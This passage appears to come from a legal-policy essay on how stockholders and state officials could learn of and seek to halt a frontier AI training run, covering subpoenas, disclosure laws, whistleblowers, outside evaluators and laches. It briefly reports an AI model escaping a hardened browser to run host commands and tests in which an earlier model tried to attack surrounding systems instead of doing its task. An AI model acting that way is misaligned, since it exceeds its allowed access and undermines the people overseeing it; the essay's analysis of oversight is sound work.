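By California's account, OpenAI's answers were slow and incomplete. When the California Attorney General sued on November 16, 47 days after serving that subpoena, he complained that OpenAI had sent only "a smattering of publicly available information", some of its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A state suing a company has a reason to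 describe it as obstructive. Still, a stockholder shouldn't expect a state to learn the dates of a training run within a few weeks. States also tend to keep what they learn confidential until they sue, and California sued 74 days after Astra's release began.

Delaware's subpoena could matter more than its late date suggests. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, oversees Delaware charities, including the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so she may be able to sue in Chancery without meeting the ownership rules for stockholders. Her agreement with OpenAI also requires the company to give her advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

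Starting a training run is not a change in governance, so that promise probably wouldn't have produced any warning about Astra. A similar promise covering every run above a stated size would give her notice before the run began, so she could sue before any of the training was done.

### Disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Publishing on release day, as OpenAI did with Astra's system card, meets that deadline but gives a plaintiff no advance warning.

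The same law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A 90-day run could begin and end between two summaries. The public can't request these reports under California's public records law, so a stockholder wouldn't see them.

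New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late for Astra. Neither state requires a developer to announce that it's starting a training run.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to giving a plaintiff advance warning. It requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a certain amount of training computation. A developer planning a very large run may know this before the run starts. But the Commission has no duty to pass the date on to stockholders in Delaware.

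### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees are by far the fastest source of warning, because they know about a run before it begins and could call a lawyer the same day. California's law protects certain employees who work on safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or inside the company. It doesn't give them the same protection if they send the training plan to a pension fund, so an employee who did that could lose their job or be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

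An employee could instead report to the state, which could then act, but the California case shows that this may take months. The state's complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former employees who warn that people could lose control of AI "in the very near term". This shows that some staff will speak publicly about the danger, but a judge deciding whether to stop one run would need more specific information, such as its start date, its planned end date and a test result.

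Alabama tried to find such people directly. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* reports that one of the 16 requests in the subpoena covers concerns about any model test, with no date limit. A full answer would give the state a list of witnesses it could interview within days. It might also discourage other employees from raising concerns, because they may not want their names given to a government.

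Outside evaluators may soon know almost as much. Inc. Russia reports that in November OpenAI announced a pilot program that lets Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations examine its experimental models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only the models and training periods it has agreed on with OpenAI beforehand, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. These evaluators could learn of a problem while a run is still under way, but they might not be able to tell anyone, since they presumably have to keep most of what they see confidential. A developer that wanted to be accountable could let them alert the Delaware attorney general if a run crossed an agreed limit.

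### Suing too late, or too early

A stockholder who knows about a run takes a risk by waiting to sue. Under the rule of *laches*, a court of equity can refuse to help a plaintiff who knew about a claim and waited unreasonably long to bring it, if the delay harmed the defendant. For an ordinary claim about directors' duties, Delaware judges usually start from a limit of three years. A plaintiff who wants an emergency order has much less time, because waiting suggests that there was no emergency. A two-month delay counted against the plaintiff in *Mody*, and the justices remarked on Rose Izzo's four-day delay in the AMC case.

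A plaintiff who delays could lose the chance to stop a training run even if the claim survives. The judge could refuse a temporary restraining order and let the case continue at its usual speed, or apply the stricter preliminary injunction test because the plaintiff helped create the urgency. In either case, the developer might finish the run before the plaintiff got another chance to stop it.

A developer could easily show that a stockholder's delay harmed it. If a run uses $4.8 million of computing a day and the stockholder does nothing for 20 days after learning about it, the developer will have spent another $96 million. It would argue that the stockholder should have objected before it spent the money.

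The two sides would also disagree about when the fund's delay began. A court may treat plaintiffs who ignored obvious warning signs as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. OpenAI could argue that everyone had known about Astra since August 1, and had known for years that the company trains ever larger models. The fund would answer that it was objecting to a specific danger, which OpenAI first disclosed on August 7, or to a specific RL run, which OpenAI first mentioned on August 18.

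So the fund has a reason to sue at once, but on August 7 it would have had little to show a judge beyond one blog post. OpenAI had called its evaluations preliminary and said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

By September 1 the fund's evidence would have been much better. OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. But the defense could have cited the same post, which reported that in tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Waiting 25 days would have given both sides more evidence, but it would have left the fund only two days before the release, so only a ruling as fast as Anthem's would have come in time.

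Suing early seems better, provided the fund asks for modest relief. It could file on August 7 and ask for expedited proceedings and for notice before OpenAI resumes paused work or releases the model. If the judge refused a TRO, the fund could ask again when the facts changed, as McCormick allowed in *Byrne*. By September 1 it would already have a judge who knew the case, and it could file a new motion that afternoon.

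A fund that isn't ready to sue could send a records demand and ask the developer to sign a *tolling agreement*, a promise not to hold the time spent on the demand against the fund later. The developer might sign willingly, because it could keep training in the meantime.
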